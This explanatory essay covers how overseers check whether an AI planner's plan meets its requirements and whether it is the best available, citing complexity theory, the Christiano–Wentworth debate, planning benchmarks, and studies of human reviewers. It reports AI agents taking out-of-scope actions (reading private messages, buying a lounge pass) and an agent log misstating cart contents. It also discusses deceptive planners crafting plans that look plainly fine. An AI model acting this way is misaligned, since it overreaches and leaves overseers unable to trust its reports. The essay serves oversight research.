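# Judging whether an AI system's plan is acceptable or the best available

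## Whether a plan works and whether a better one exists

AI systems now produce plans as well as answers, such as a rota for a hospital ward, a series of laboratory experiments, or the architecture of a large piece of software. An overseer, which may be a person, a team or a weaker AI system, then has to decide whether the plan goes ahead. The planner, meaning the AI system that searched for the plan and proposed it, may have considered far more possibilities than the overseer could. The overseer can ask whether the plan does everything it has to do and whether it is the best plan available. These questions involve different kinds of claim, and evidence that settles whether a plan works can be almost no help in deciding whether a better one exists.

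Most of the terms used here come from optimization, the branch of mathematics concerned with choosing the best option from a set. A plan is a full description of what to do. A requirement is a condition the plan must meet, such as a deadline or a budget. A plan is acceptable if it meets every stated requirement. An objective is the quantity used to rank acceptable plans, such as cost or finishing time. An acceptable plan is best if no other acceptable plan beats it on the objective, so several plans can tie for best.

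Let F be the set of acceptable plans and f(x) the objective value of plan x, with lower values better. Plan x is acceptable if x ∈ F, and it is best if also f(x) ≤ f(y) for every y ∈ F. An overseer needs only x and the requirements to check that x is acceptable. Checking that x is best also requires showing that no other acceptable plan has a lower objective value, including plans nobody has thought of.

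### Seven jobs and three crews

Suppose a contractor has three equally fast crews and seven jobs, which take 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3 hours. The requirements are that each job goes to exactly one crew, a crew does one job at a time, and everything is finished within 12 hours. The objective is to minimize the time at which the last crew finishes.

The planner proposes giving one crew tasks of 5, 3 and 3 hours, another crew tasks of 5 and 3 hours, and the remaining crew two 4-hour tasks. The crews work for 11, 8 and 8 hours, so the whole job finishes in 11 hours.

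The overseer can confirm that the plan is acceptable in under a minute by ticking off the seven jobs, working out three sums and comparing each with 12. The overseer doesn't need to know how the planner found the schedule, or whether the planner is honest, because these checks rely only on the schedule itself.

Two crews stand idle for the last three hours, which suggests that a faster plan might exist. Moving a 3-hour job from the busy crew to either of the others gives that crew 11 hours of work, and moving the 5-hour job makes the plan slower. If an overseer tries all six of these moves and none helps, that is only weak evidence that 11 hours is the limit, because seven jobs can be assigned to three crews in 3⁷ = 2,187 ways, or 365 if it doesn't matter which crew gets which set of jobs.

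A laptop can try all 365 groupings. With fifty jobs there are about 1.2 × 10²³, and a machine that tested a billion every second would need nearly four million years. Checking that a fifty-job plan meets the deadline still only requires ticking off fifty jobs and adding up three totals. Much faster methods than trying every grouping exist, and they work very well when each job takes a small whole number of hours. But unless such a method comes with an argument that none of the groupings it skipped is better, the overseer can't tell whether the plan is the best available.

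The asymmetry comes from the form of the two statements. One example proves that an acceptable plan exists. "No better plan exists" is a statement about all plans, so no single example can prove it, but one better plan, such as a 10-hour schedule, would disprove it.

### NP and coNP

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, has names for these two forms, NP and coNP. In this field, a computation is fast if its number of steps grows no quicker than some fixed power of the input's size (polynomial time), and a proof is short if its length has the same kind of limit. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every true "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check fast. coNP is the class where every true "no" has such a proof. Bulut and Ralphs (2021), in *On the Complexity of Inverse Mixed Integer Linear Optimization*, observe that questions in NP typically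 ask whether something with a given property exists, and questions in coNP typically ask whether everything has it.

They then sort the questions that arise around an optimization problem. Carried over to the schedule, the sorting looks like this:

| Question | Type | Short proof of "yes" | Short proof of "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the crews finish within 11 hours? | NP | Any schedule that does it | None known that works in general |
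| Does every schedule take at least 11 hours? | coNP | None known that works in general | One faster schedule |
| Is 11 hours the shortest possible finish? | One of each | An 11-hour schedule, plus a proof that nothing is faster | One faster schedule |

An overseer faces the question in the bottom row when a planner claims to have found the best plan. Bulut and Ralphs place questions of that type in a class called Dᴾ, whose members combine one NP question with one coNP question. They note that most algorithms for this kind of optimization build the two halves separately. One half is a plan, and the other is a bound, a value that provably no acceptable plan can beat. If the plan's value equals the bound, the plan is the best available.

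This differs from the better-known P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog *Computational Complexity*, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300. But a computer can quickly check a proposed group by looking up its 44,850 pairs. Showing that no such group exists is a separate task, and checking one group's pairs doesn't help with it.

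Some best plans almost certainly have no short proof that they are best. Many scheduling problems are NP-hard, which means that a computer can quickly translate any question in NP into a question about schedules. Suppose that for one such problem, every case had a best schedule with a short, quickly checkable proof that it was best. If someone asked whether a set of jobs could finish within 20 hours, and the best schedule took 22, that schedule and its proof would together be a short proof that the answer is "no". NP questions are otherwise guaranteed short proofs only when the answer is "yes". Since every NP question translates into a question of this kind, every NP question would now have short proofs of "no" as well, and NP and coNP would be the same class.

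Most researchers think NP and coNP differ, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP then coNP would equal NP too, and on 3 December 2026 Fortnow still described P versus NP as open. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof of an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, which Anthropic released in November. In October OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how slow certain hard searches have to be. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the new algorithm still needs time that grows faster than any polynomial. Hard searches are therefore somewhat easier than people had assumed, but the obstacle to short proofs of optimality remains.

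If NP ≠ coNP, not every optimal plan has a short proof of optimality, but many do, and an overseer needs one only for the plan under review. For instance, Li and Hai (2026), in *CASP*, describe an optimization method that supplies checkable proofs of optimality for one recognisable class of cases. Fortnow makes a similar point about search, that P ≠ NP could be true while existing solvers still work well on the problems people care about. A finite problem like the schedule always has at least one proof, the complete list of alternatives with their finishing times, but such proofs can be very long. *Helly systems and certificates in optimization* (2021) notes that one classic type of optimality proof is often exponentially long in the size of the problem.

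### Plans that nobody can list

All of this assumes that someone has written down the problem, but nobody has done so for many of the plans people most want from AI systems.

Suppose the planner proposes a three-year research programme to find a cheaper battery. Some requirements are as easy to check as the 12-hour deadline, such as whether the programme fits the budget and uses equipment that the company owns. The claim that no better programme exists is much harder to establish than it was for the crews. Seven jobs and three crews determine every possible schedule, so "every schedule" has a definite meaning even when there are too many to try. There is no similar way to generate every possible research programme, because a chemist may think of an experiment next month that appears in no description of the options today. The claim still concerns all plans, but the set F no longer has a definite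 boundary.

The objective is incomplete too. "Cheaper" leaves open how much delay the company would accept for a more certain result, or how much it would value a failed experiment that saves the next team a year. Managers often discover which of these they care about when they see two programmes side by side. A business strategy has the same gaps in its objective, and also in its requirements. A plan can fail to "keep the trust of existing customers", but no one can calculate that trust by adding up figures.

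In a discussion under his post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth gives an example of a choice that is hard because he can't specify the objective. He imagines shopping for the refrigerator that is best by his own long-term values. The shop lists only a few options, so search is easy, but he has no idea how to write down a test that only the best refrigerator would pass. If an AI system gave him a mathematical proof that one refrigerator was best by his values, he could not tell whether the proof started from correct assumptions about those values. He concludes that the problem is "decidedly not in NP".

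Another commenter objected that this misdescribes the difficulty. NP and related classes apply to problems that someone has already stated precisely. If Wentworth had a fast scoring rule, he could easily score every refrigerator in the shop and pick the best. Without such a rule, there is no computational problem to classify. The commenter is right about the terminology, and the distinction matters in practice. A faster computer helps with fifty jobs and three crews, but it doesn't help choose a refrigerator when no one has specified what the buyer wants.

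Carrying out a plan doesn't always show whether it was acceptable either. Wentworth also describes a product that works only if all of a hundred workers do their parts correctly. When the product fails, the worker who built one backup connector still can't tell whether that connector was any good, because finding out which parts failed would be a large project.

### The dispute over whether checking is easier than doing

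Whether people can safely hand work to AI systems more capable than they are depends a good deal on how well they can judge the results. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems on human feedback, has long argued that judging work is easier than producing it, a view usually stated as "verification is easier than generation." He and Wentworth have debated this publicly, largely in online discussions of whether AI systems could do the research needed to make later AI systems safe.

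Christiano's cases come from ordinary technical work. A mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. Confirming that someone has built a working quantum computer is far easier than building one. Physicists can verify that general relativity explains the known observations with much less effort than it took to invent the theory. These cases mostly concern acceptability. Someone who tests a quantum computer and finds that it works does not learn whether a better design was possible at the same price.

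Wentworth's best-known counterexample also concerns acceptability. The task is to supply a computer program that eventually halts, which takes seconds, since a single line that prints a word and stops will do. The overseer must decide whether a given program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly for every program. Checking is therefore impossible in general, even though the requirement is easy to meet and involves only a yes or no, with no objective or ranking. Wentworth thinks people took the slogan that checking is easier than finding from P versus NP, but NP by definition contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check. The mathematics supports the weaker statement that where checking is easy, it is easier than finding.

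Christiano replied that an overseer doesn't have to judge every program. If somebody wants a program that halts and receives one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and halts only if it finds one, they should reject it and ask for another. He gave a similar example in which the task is to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.000001 inches would require precise instruments and some agreement on what "tall" means, but the overseer can just ask for a taller pile.

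This is a strong reply when the question is whether a plan is acceptable. Instead of classifying every submission correctly, which is impossible, the overseer only has to avoid ever approving a bad plan and recognise enough good ones to get the work done, which is manageable. The overseer will reject some plans that would have worked. In most practical settings this loss is small because there are many acceptable plans, but it is larger when the overseer can't follow any of the plans that work.

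Sending a plan back and asking for another helps much less with checking the claim that a plan is best. Suppose the overseer can't tell whether anything beats the 11-hour schedule, sends it back and receives a different 11-hour schedule. It is exactly as hard as before to tell whether any schedule finishes sooner than 11 hours, because the answer doesn't depend on which 11-hour schedule was proposed. The overseer can ask for a clearer proof and will sometimes get one, but there may be no short proof. An overseer who rejects everything hard to check may also reject the best plan, and will end up with at most the best of the easily checked plans.

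Wentworth's answer to the reply still concerns only whether a plan is acceptable. Asking again works when the overseer notices that a submission is doubtful, but a deceptive planner will look for plans that seem plainly fine. A commenter under Wentworth's 2024 post made the same distinction. A reviewer who is unsure about an output can reject it or ask for an explanation, so the risky outputs are those the reviewer feels sure about but has misread. The commenter expected such cases to be rare with a good reviewer, though bugs do slip through.

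Christiano responded that hidden flaws are hard to find but usually easy to recognise once pointed out. He had looked at entries to a contest for programs with concealed malicious behaviour, and thought that laypeople could quickly see the trick when shown it. Wentworth doubted that this proved much, since people would fail to notice the flaws that are hard to recognise even then. Christiano suggested looking at cases where the truth eventually becomes clear, such as when a person who claims to have found a security hole demonstrates it by breaking in. This is a good suggestion, but it covers only half of the problem. A successful break-in proves that the software is insecure, but nothing so direct can prove that it is secure, because "there is no hole" is again a claim about everything an attacker might try. Some requirements have the same universal form as a claim of optimality, and they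 are hard to check for much the same reason.

In the 2024 post, Wentworth looks at consumer products he has bought for his house, including a keyboard, a water bottle, flip-flops and a refrigerator. He expects that if he picked one at random and researched it deeply, he would usually find flaws that he had missed and would gladly have paid to fix. Because buyers don't notice these flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He mentions an earlier argument with Christiano about single-hose portable air conditioners. These cool the room they are in, but they also blow some indoor air outside, and warm air leaks in to replace it.

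Applied to plans, Wentworth's refrigerator argument is about whether a better one exists. The refrigerator keeps food cold, but the buyer has failed to detect that a better one was available, or could have been, for a price worth paying. The objections in the comments are mostly about acceptability. One commenter can tell that a water bottle is watertight and that a pepper grinder grinds pepper, without knowing how to make either. Both sides can be right, since everything in a house can work and still have room for improvement. Another commenter complained that Wentworth had switched claims. The slogan is that checking is *easier than* producing, so unnoticed flaws in a refrigerator count against it only if building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing them. That seems correct as a defence of the slogan, but it is less reassuring to an overseer, who has to decide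 on a plan whether or not producing it was harder than checking it.

The commenters also disputed Wentworth's account of Christiano's view. One said that Christiano doesn't think checking is easy in general, and that he considers it hard to tell whether a job candidate is any good. A commenter also pointed out that Christiano didn't reply under the post.

When someone accused Wentworth of sliding from "some properties are hard to verify" to "most important properties are", he said that he didn't need the larger claim, only one property that people can't verify and that their survival depends on. His candidates include strategic deception and whether a system builds another AI system. An overseer who accepts any plan that works, rather than looking for the best one, could still be unable to verify such a requirement. A more hopeful commenter answered that strategic deception covers a large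 set of features, and that overseers can verify some of them. That gives an overseer evidence about the danger, but whether it is enough depends on which requirements remain unchecked.

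## Checking that a plan meets its requirements

To check whether a plan is acceptable, an overseer should first write each requirement as a test that the plan can pass or fail. For the contractor's schedule, the overseer needs to count how often each job appears, look for overlaps in each crew's hours, and compare the latest finish time with the 12-hour deadline. Vaguer requirements need rewording before they can be tested. For example, "don't exhaust the crews" could become "no crew works more than 10 hours", which the planner's 11-hour schedule fails.

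Next, the overseer runs the plan or simulates it. To simulate a schedule, the overseer moves through the day hour by hour and notes who is doing what. With software, the overseer can run the program on a copy of the data. This step matters because many requirements apply partway through a plan. For example, a delivery van can be within its weight limit when it leaves the depot and when it returns, but exceed the limit between the second and third stops.

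The overseer then tests each requirement separately and does not combine the results. Suppose the planner leaves one 3-hour job out of the busiest crew's day. All three crews now finish in 8 hours, no jobs overlap, and the schedule looks three hours better than the original. Only counting the jobs reveals the omission. An overseer who combined the results into a single score might well prefer this schedule. The planner can also use the separate results to see what to repair.

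Finally, the overseer works out the objective from the plan itself. If the planner reports a 10-hour finish for crews that work 11, 8 and 8 hours, the right figure is 11. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) gave six AI models 200 optimization tasks and compared the objective value each model reported with the true value of its plan. Every model misstated the value on at least 20 tasks, and the worst did so on 34. GPT-5.2-pro once reported 2.3 times the true figure for a plan that was otherwise correct, and Gemini 3 Pro sometimes gave percentages where the task called for decimals. These errors look more like slips than attempts to deceive, but either way, an overseer who used the reported numbers to rank plans would have made mistakes.

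### Plan validators

Plan validators are programs that carry out these checks on plans written in a formal language. A standard one, VAL, reads the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). In PDDL, each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the changes it makes. The validator starts from the initial state, checks the first action's preconditions, applies its effects and moves on to the next action. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when the validator reaches it and the final state satisfies every goal.

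Researchers often test planners on Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a single hand rearranges towers of blocks. The hand can lift a block only if the hand is empty and nothing sits on top of the block. A validator checks preconditions like these at each step, which is easy even for a plan of a thousand steps. If a plan lifts one block and then tries to lift another while still holding the first, the validator rejects the plan at the second lift because the hand isn't empty.

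Checking that a plan meets its requirements doesn't show whether a shorter plan exists. *Scaling LLM Planning* (Kang, 2025) separates three grades of plan. A sound plan can run from start to finish, a valid plan also reaches the goal, and an optimal plan reaches it in the fewest steps. Kang tested several open models, all now well behind the best. On solvable tasks, the strongest of them produced sound plans 91% of the time, valid plans 85% and optimal plans 69%. To judge optimality, Kang needed a separate planning program that searched for the shortest plans.

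Kang couldn't use VAL for the first two grades either, because it didn't support some of the PDDL features the tasks needed. A validator can check only plans written in its language, and most of a three-year battery research programme can't be written in one.

A failed check also doesn't show whether any other plan could pass. If the contractor had set a 6-hour deadline, every schedule would fail, but a validator would only reject them one at a time, without reporting that the deadline was impossible. The models in Kang's study also had trouble recognising impossible tasks.

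### How often AI systems' plans pass

ConstraintBench applies the whole procedure to ten kinds of business problem, such as staffing shifts, routing vehicles and packing bins, with 20 tasks of each kind. Each model read a description in ordinary English and had one attempt to return a plan in a fixed format. It couldn't use a solver, a program that searches for the best plan and proves it is the best.

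A deterministic checker then confirmed that the plan was complete and referred only to things that existed in the task. It tested every requirement, recomputed the objective, and compared the result with the value that the commercial solver Gurobi had already proved to be the best possible. A plan that broke even one requirement counted as a failure.

GPT-5.2-pro did best. It met all the requirements on 65.0% of tasks, and on 30.5% it also came within 0.1% of the best possible value. Across the six models, acceptable plans averaged between 89% and 96% of the best value, so most of them were decent plans that missed the optimum. The averages for five of the ten kinds of problem show how loosely the two standards are connected:

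| Kind of problem | Met every requirement | Also within 0.1% of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 85.0% | 0.0% |
| Production mix | 83.3% | 56.7% |
| Shift scheduling | 70.8% | 42.5% |
| Vehicle routing | 41.7% | 0.0% |
| Crew assignment | 0.8% | 0.0% |

In facility location, the planner decides which warehouses to open and which customers each one serves. GPT-5.2-pro met every requirement on all 20 of these tasks, but neither it nor any other model found the best plan for any of them. Acceptable plans typically cost about 9% more than necessary, and the closest any model came was 0.8% above the lowest possible cost. Tso and colleagues suggest that the models followed sensible rules of thumb, such as opening cheap warehouses and assigning customers to nearby ones. An overseer who tested only the requirements would have accepted all 20 of GPT-5.2-pro's plans without learning that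 a cheaper one existed each time.

The 0.1% cut-off is strict. If plans within 5% of the best value counted as successes, the facility location figure would rise from zero to about 23%. Whether a 5% loss is tolerable depends on what the warehouses cost.

The optimality scores also have a selection effect, because Tso and colleagues discarded every task for which Gurobi couldn't prove the best value within its time limit. The 30.5% therefore applies to problems whose best value a solver can prove, and is little evidence about harder problems, where an overseer would most want to know whether a plan is the best available. The checker could still have judged whether plans for the discarded tasks were acceptable, because testing the requirements doesn't depend on such a proof.

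Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, avoided the need for a solver by choosing Blocksworld problems simple enough for a formula to give the shortest plan. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to build a new tower from target blocks buried in existing towers. Each block on top of a target has to move to the table, which takes two actions. Every target except the bottom one then takes two more actions to stack. If n is the number of targets and dᵢ is the number of blocks on top of target i, the shortest plan has

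2(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) + 2(n − 1) actions.

One of the smaller problems has 50 blocks and two targets, with seven blocks on one target and three on the other. The formula gives 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 actions, and the model found a 22-action plan.

In one set of 43 problems, each tower held a single target, so the model could deal with one tower at a time. In another set of 50, each tower held two targets and the goal alternated between towers. VAL checked all the plans. The share of valid plans stayed about as high in the second set, but the share of optimal plans fell from 21% to 10%, and valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. With eight towers, for example, VAL accepts both the model's plan of 110 actions and one that needs only 84.

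Bohnet and colleagues report a success rate of about 58% in both sets, but the counts in their appendix add up to 14 valid plans out of 43 (33%) and 18 out of 50 (36%). The share of valid plans didn't fall by either calculation.

In another series of problems, the model had to retrieve one block from towers up to nearly a thousand blocks high. It solved only 13 of 48 problems, but each of its valid plans was also the shortest possible. Its valid plans were not always optimal when goals interleaved, so the tower results alone could have misled someone into thinking they were.

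In *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability*, Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2026) tested two newer models than those in both studies, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on different problems. A plan counted as a success only if it was both acceptable and the best available. When the models answered directly, neither succeeded on any of 100 scheduling tasks, and they succeeded on about a third of an easier set. When they instead planned and wrote code that stated the problem for an exact solver, they succeeded on 56% and 59% of the scheduling tasks.

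In one of these tasks, six jobs share a machine, and four rules each require one job to come before another. In its direct answer, GPT-5.5 starts job 1 at time 2 and job 2 at time 5, although job 2 has to come first. The schedule follows the other three rules, so it looks plausible at a glance, but testing each rule separately reveals the error at once.

These two models also have successors, so none of the scores shows what the best AI systems can do at the end of 2026. The scores are better evidence that how often a planner's plans are acceptable can be a very poor guide to how close they are to the best.

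### When a bad plan passes every test

A solver's guarantee covers only the problem the solver is given. In the work by Orvalho and colleagues, the AI model wrote that problem, so if the model left out a requirement, the solver would find the best plan for the wrong problem. Similarly, a plan can pass every test on an overseer's list and still fail a requirement that the list leaves out.

A check can omit a requirement even when the task states it. In the six-job example, GPT-5.5 used the solver to produce a schedule that obeys all four ordering rules and misses just one preferred finishing time, which no schedule could meet. The task also says that, among equally good schedules, the planner should choose the one with the earliest start times when compared job by job, beginning with job 0. The solver's schedule starts job 0 at time 4, but running the jobs in the order 5, 0, 3, 4, 2, 1 from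 time 0 incurs the same penalty and starts job 0 at time 1. Orvalho and colleagues accept any schedule with the lowest penalty, so they don't test the rule about ties. That omission is unimportant here, but an overseer could leave out a safety rule in the same way.

More often, nobody states the requirement. Suppose one of the contractor's 3-hour jobs is to paint a ceiling that another crew plasters in a 4-hour job. The contractor didn't say that the plastering must come first, because every builder knows it, so a schedule that puts the painting first passes all three tests.

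People also discover requirements as they go. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people using a web-browsing AI agent and found that users' idea of a correct result often changed while the agent worked. An overseer who adds a test after seeing one plan should also run it on the earlier plans, since some may have passed only because the test was missing.

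The test can be wrong. On ConstraintBench's project-planning tasks, only 8.3% of plans were acceptable, mostly because all six models gave activities too little time on nearly every task. Tso and colleagues conclude that the models misunderstood how durations work, but the task description and the checker may instead have counted time differently. For example, a three-period activity that starts in period 2 ends in period 4 if period 2 counts towards its duration, and in period 5 if it doesn't. Either explanation would produce the same failures, so when every planner fails the same test, the overseer should reread the test before blaming the planners.

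A simulation can also mislead the overseer. The contractor's schedule passes because the busiest crew's jobs are estimated to take 5, 3 and 3 hours. If every job takes 9% longer than estimated, the crew finishes just inside the 12-hour limit, but at 10% longer it finishes six minutes late. The overseer can discover this by repeating the simulation with longer times. However, this only tests the assumptions someone thought to vary. VAL has the same limitation, because it checks a plan against a description of the world. If the hand never drops a block in that description, VAL will pass plans that fail when the real hand drops one.

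This problem is worse for AI agents that act in many different settings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that no test before deployment can list every sequence of actions such an agent might take, and that people therefore need to supervise it while it runs. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of incidents involving agents, describes cases in which an agent misunderstood the situation and carried the mistake into later steps without the user seeing anything wrong. The overseer has a chance to catch such mistakes by checking the real state of the work at intervals, as well as the plan at the start.

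Some plans meet a requirement as written but don't serve its purpose. The painting crew might count its job as finished when the last coat goes on, hours before anyone can use the room. The schedule would then meet the 12-hour deadline, but the client still couldn't move in. The overseer can reduce this risk by asking what each requirement is for and testing that directly, in this case by checking whether the room is usable at hour 12. None of these checks would reveal an objective that ranks plans badly.

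### People who approve plans

Many requirements never become automatic tests, so a person reads the plan and decides. Several studies have measured how well this works.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) asked 248 people to review an AI agent's plans for six everyday tasks, including booking a flight and paying a credit card bill. Three of the six plans had flaws. About half the participants could edit the plans, while the other 127 could only say whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. In that second group, between 3% and 21% of people distrusted a flawed plan, depending on the plan and the version of the experiment. On average, they trusted flawed and sound plans equally often, about 87% of the time, so their approval gave almost no information about which plans had flaws.

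That comparison is a little harsh, since some of the flaws were minor. The agent carried out the flawed credit card plan correctly more than 70% of the time, so trusting that plan wasn't foolish. The clearest case of misplaced trust is a currency task in which the user asked for two transactions. The plan put both in one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it always dropped one of them. Nobody who had to use the original plan got a correct result, yet only 11% of people in one version of the experiment and 20% in the other distrusted it.

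Letting people edit the plans improved the currency plan slightly, from 2.0 to about 2.3 on a five-point scale, but made all three sound plans worse. He and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old. Later models make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't make reviewers any better at noticing the ones that remain.

One remedy is to make reviewers think harder. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people, who reviewed plans for five writing tasks and the resulting drafts. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. Some participants had to identify an assumption behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step failed, some did both, and the rest only clicked to proceed.

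Reviewers were less accurate on flawed plans than on sound ones. Those who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans, but the difference from those who just clicked through wasn't statistically significant. A second analysis that adjusted for differences between tasks and participants reversed both results, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the prompt to look for assumptions helps.

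People seem to do better when they judge one action at a time, though they still approve many bad ones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve or reject every action allowed 40% of these. Much of that came from a fairly harmless call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved, while between 21% and 35% approved each of the other six. Participants judged single actions described in plain language rather than whole plans, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those of He and colleagues, but they suggest that a bad step is easier to reject when it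 stands alone.

Another group in Yan's experiment wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act. They then approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions that came to them, and writing the rules themselves didn't make them stricter.

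Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied what happens when people can edit the plan, watch the agent work and approve important actions. Twelve employees of a large technology firm tried three tasks. One of nine attempts to order a pizza went wrong, as did five of ten attempts to collect recipes and ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from an annual aquarium pass. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three additions to the cart. The participant believed the log and didn't check the cart, which contained only two of them.

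The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, much as an overseer would before writing tests. In a second small study, people found errors faster with the display, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. Listing the requirements helps only if the person then checks each one against the result. People who thought a wrong answer was right often pointed to the agent's "reasonable" process instead.

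People are much better at noticing a defect when a test fails than when every test passes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and sometimes had a defect that passed every check. Participants readily identified the faulty code when a check failed, but when the checks passed, they often missed the defect and still felt highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and some saw evidence of it and misread it. An overseer can't assume that a person's approval will make up for a missing test, because passing the other tests also leads people to stop looking for defects.

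## Calculating how much better another plan could be

The contractor's 11-hour schedule works, but a faster one may exist, and showing that none does can take a very long proof. Proving that no schedule is *much* faster is often easy, and it may be enough, since few contractors would pay for another search that could save at most ten minutes.

An overseer can calculate an upper limit on how good a plan could be by dropping or loosening a requirement and solving the easier problem, called a relaxation, exactly. Every plan that meets the original requirements also meets the looser ones, so the best plan for the relaxation is at least as good as the best plan for the original problem. Its value is therefore an upper limit for every plan that meets the original requirements.

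In symbols, let R be the set of plans that the looser requirements allow, which contains F, the set of acceptable plans. For any proposed plan x in F,

min f over R ≤ min f over F ≤ f(x).

When the objective is a cost, this means

bound ≤ best cost ≤ cost of the proposed plan.

The overseer knows the two outer numbers but not the middle one. The distance between them is the gap, which people usually give as a percentage:

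gap = (cost of the proposed plan − bound) ÷ bound.

If the gap is 5%, the proposed plan costs at most 5% more than the best one. Some software divides by the cost of the plan instead, so gaps from different programs are directly comparable only if the programs use the same formula. When higher is better, as with profit, the inequalities reverse and the bound is an upper limit.

The contractor must give each job to exactly one crew, which makes the problem harder. If the crews could split jobs freely, they could share the 27 hours of work equally and all finish after 27 ÷ 3 = 9 hours. No schedule can be shorter, with or without splitting, because three crews do at most three hours of work in each hour. The gap for the 11-hour schedule is therefore (11 − 9) ÷ 9, or 22%.

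The contractor now knows that a better schedule could save two hours at most. A 9-hour schedule may not exist, because the bound comes from a schedule that can split jobs into pieces. But the calculation takes only one division, even for fifty jobs.

### When the bound is weak

Now suppose the three crews have four jobs of 5 hours each. Averaging gives a lower bound of 20 ÷ 3, or about 6.67 hours. But some crew has to take two jobs, so no schedule can finish in under 10 hours. A 10-hour schedule is therefore the best available, even though its gap from the averaging bound is 50%.

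A large gap can therefore come from a poor plan or a poor bound, and the overseer can't tell which from the number alone. The overseer can look for a better plan, which would lower the top figure, or for a better bound, which would raise the bottom one.

The better bound here comes from rounding. Four jobs among three crews is an average of 1.33 each, and since a job can't be split, at least one crew must do two or more. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), which describes a widely used solver, includes a general version of this rounding step among the arguments the solver can use to justify its bounds.

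The same reasoning is less useful for the original seven jobs. The four longest take 5, 5, 4 and 4 hours, and two of them must share a crew, so no schedule can finish in under 8 hours. Averaging gives a stronger bound of 9 hours. When an overseer has several valid lower bounds on a quantity that a plan should minimize, the highest is the most useful.

### A tour of 1.33 billion stars

Mathematicians sometimes report a bound because they cannot prove that a solution is optimal. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every point on a map and returns to the start. In *1,331,906,450 Stars*, Applegate, Cook and Helsgaun found a tour of 1.33 billion stars, using positions from the European Space Agency's Gaia survey. The tour is 4,961,937,077 parsecs long, or about 16.2 billion light years.

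It is hard to tell from that figure whether the tour is good. One rough check is to compare its average step with the average distance between stars in the Milky Way, which NASA gives as just over four light years. The tour's average step is about three times as long, so the tour looks terrible by this measure.

Any tour has to arrive at each star and leave it again, so its length must be at least half the sum of every star's distances to its two nearest neighbours. This relaxation drops the requirement that all the links join into a single loop. Applegate and colleagues got a stronger bound from linear programming, which can count a fraction of a link instead of treating it as either present or absent. They found that no tour can be shorter than 4,943,597,110 parsecs, so their own tour is at most 1.0038 times as long as the shortest.

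The researchers think their tour is probably much closer to the shortest possible than the gap suggests, and they attribute most of the gap to a weak bound. Results on smaller maps make that plausible. University of Waterloo's *3D Star TSPs* lists tours proved shortest for up to 119,614 stars. Its tour of 2,079,471 stars is nearly 29 million parsecs long and at most 213.4 parsecs longer than the shortest possible tour.

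For someone who wanted to make the journey, 0.38% might well be close enough, but it would not satisfy a mathematician who wanted to know the shortest tour. The bound also doesn't show which links in the present tour are wrong.

### Who can supply the bound

Finding a good bound can be as hard as finding a good plan, so the overseer may need to ask an AI system for one, perhaps even the planner. This is safe if the bound comes with an argument that the overseer can check.

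For the seven jobs, let T be the number of hours until the last crew finishes. No crew works more than T hours, so the three crews together work at most 3T hours. They have 27 hours of work to do, so 3T ≥ 27 and T ≥ 9. An overseer can check this argument without knowing who wrote it or why.

Much larger bounds can have the same form. *Matching in Random-Order Streams via Historical Deletion Bounds* (2026), a paper in theoretical computer science, proves a bound by adding up inequalities, each multiplied by a chosen number. A computer search found these multipliers, but after rounding they were wrong by up to about 10⁻¹⁶ and needed a small repair. A separate program then rebuilt the inequalities without using the optimizer's code and checked 996,325 conditions in exact fractions. A second check used the proof language Lean. Neither check relies on the search having worked properly, because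 anyone can test the multipliers directly.

*The Refutation Gap* (2026) credits the general idea to McConnell and colleagues, who used the term "certifying algorithm" for a program that returns evidence the user can use to check its answer. SCIP's developers adopted this approach because their program is too complex for anyone to prove it free of errors. SCIP can write its claimed bounds and the reasoning behind them to a file, which a much simpler program then checks.

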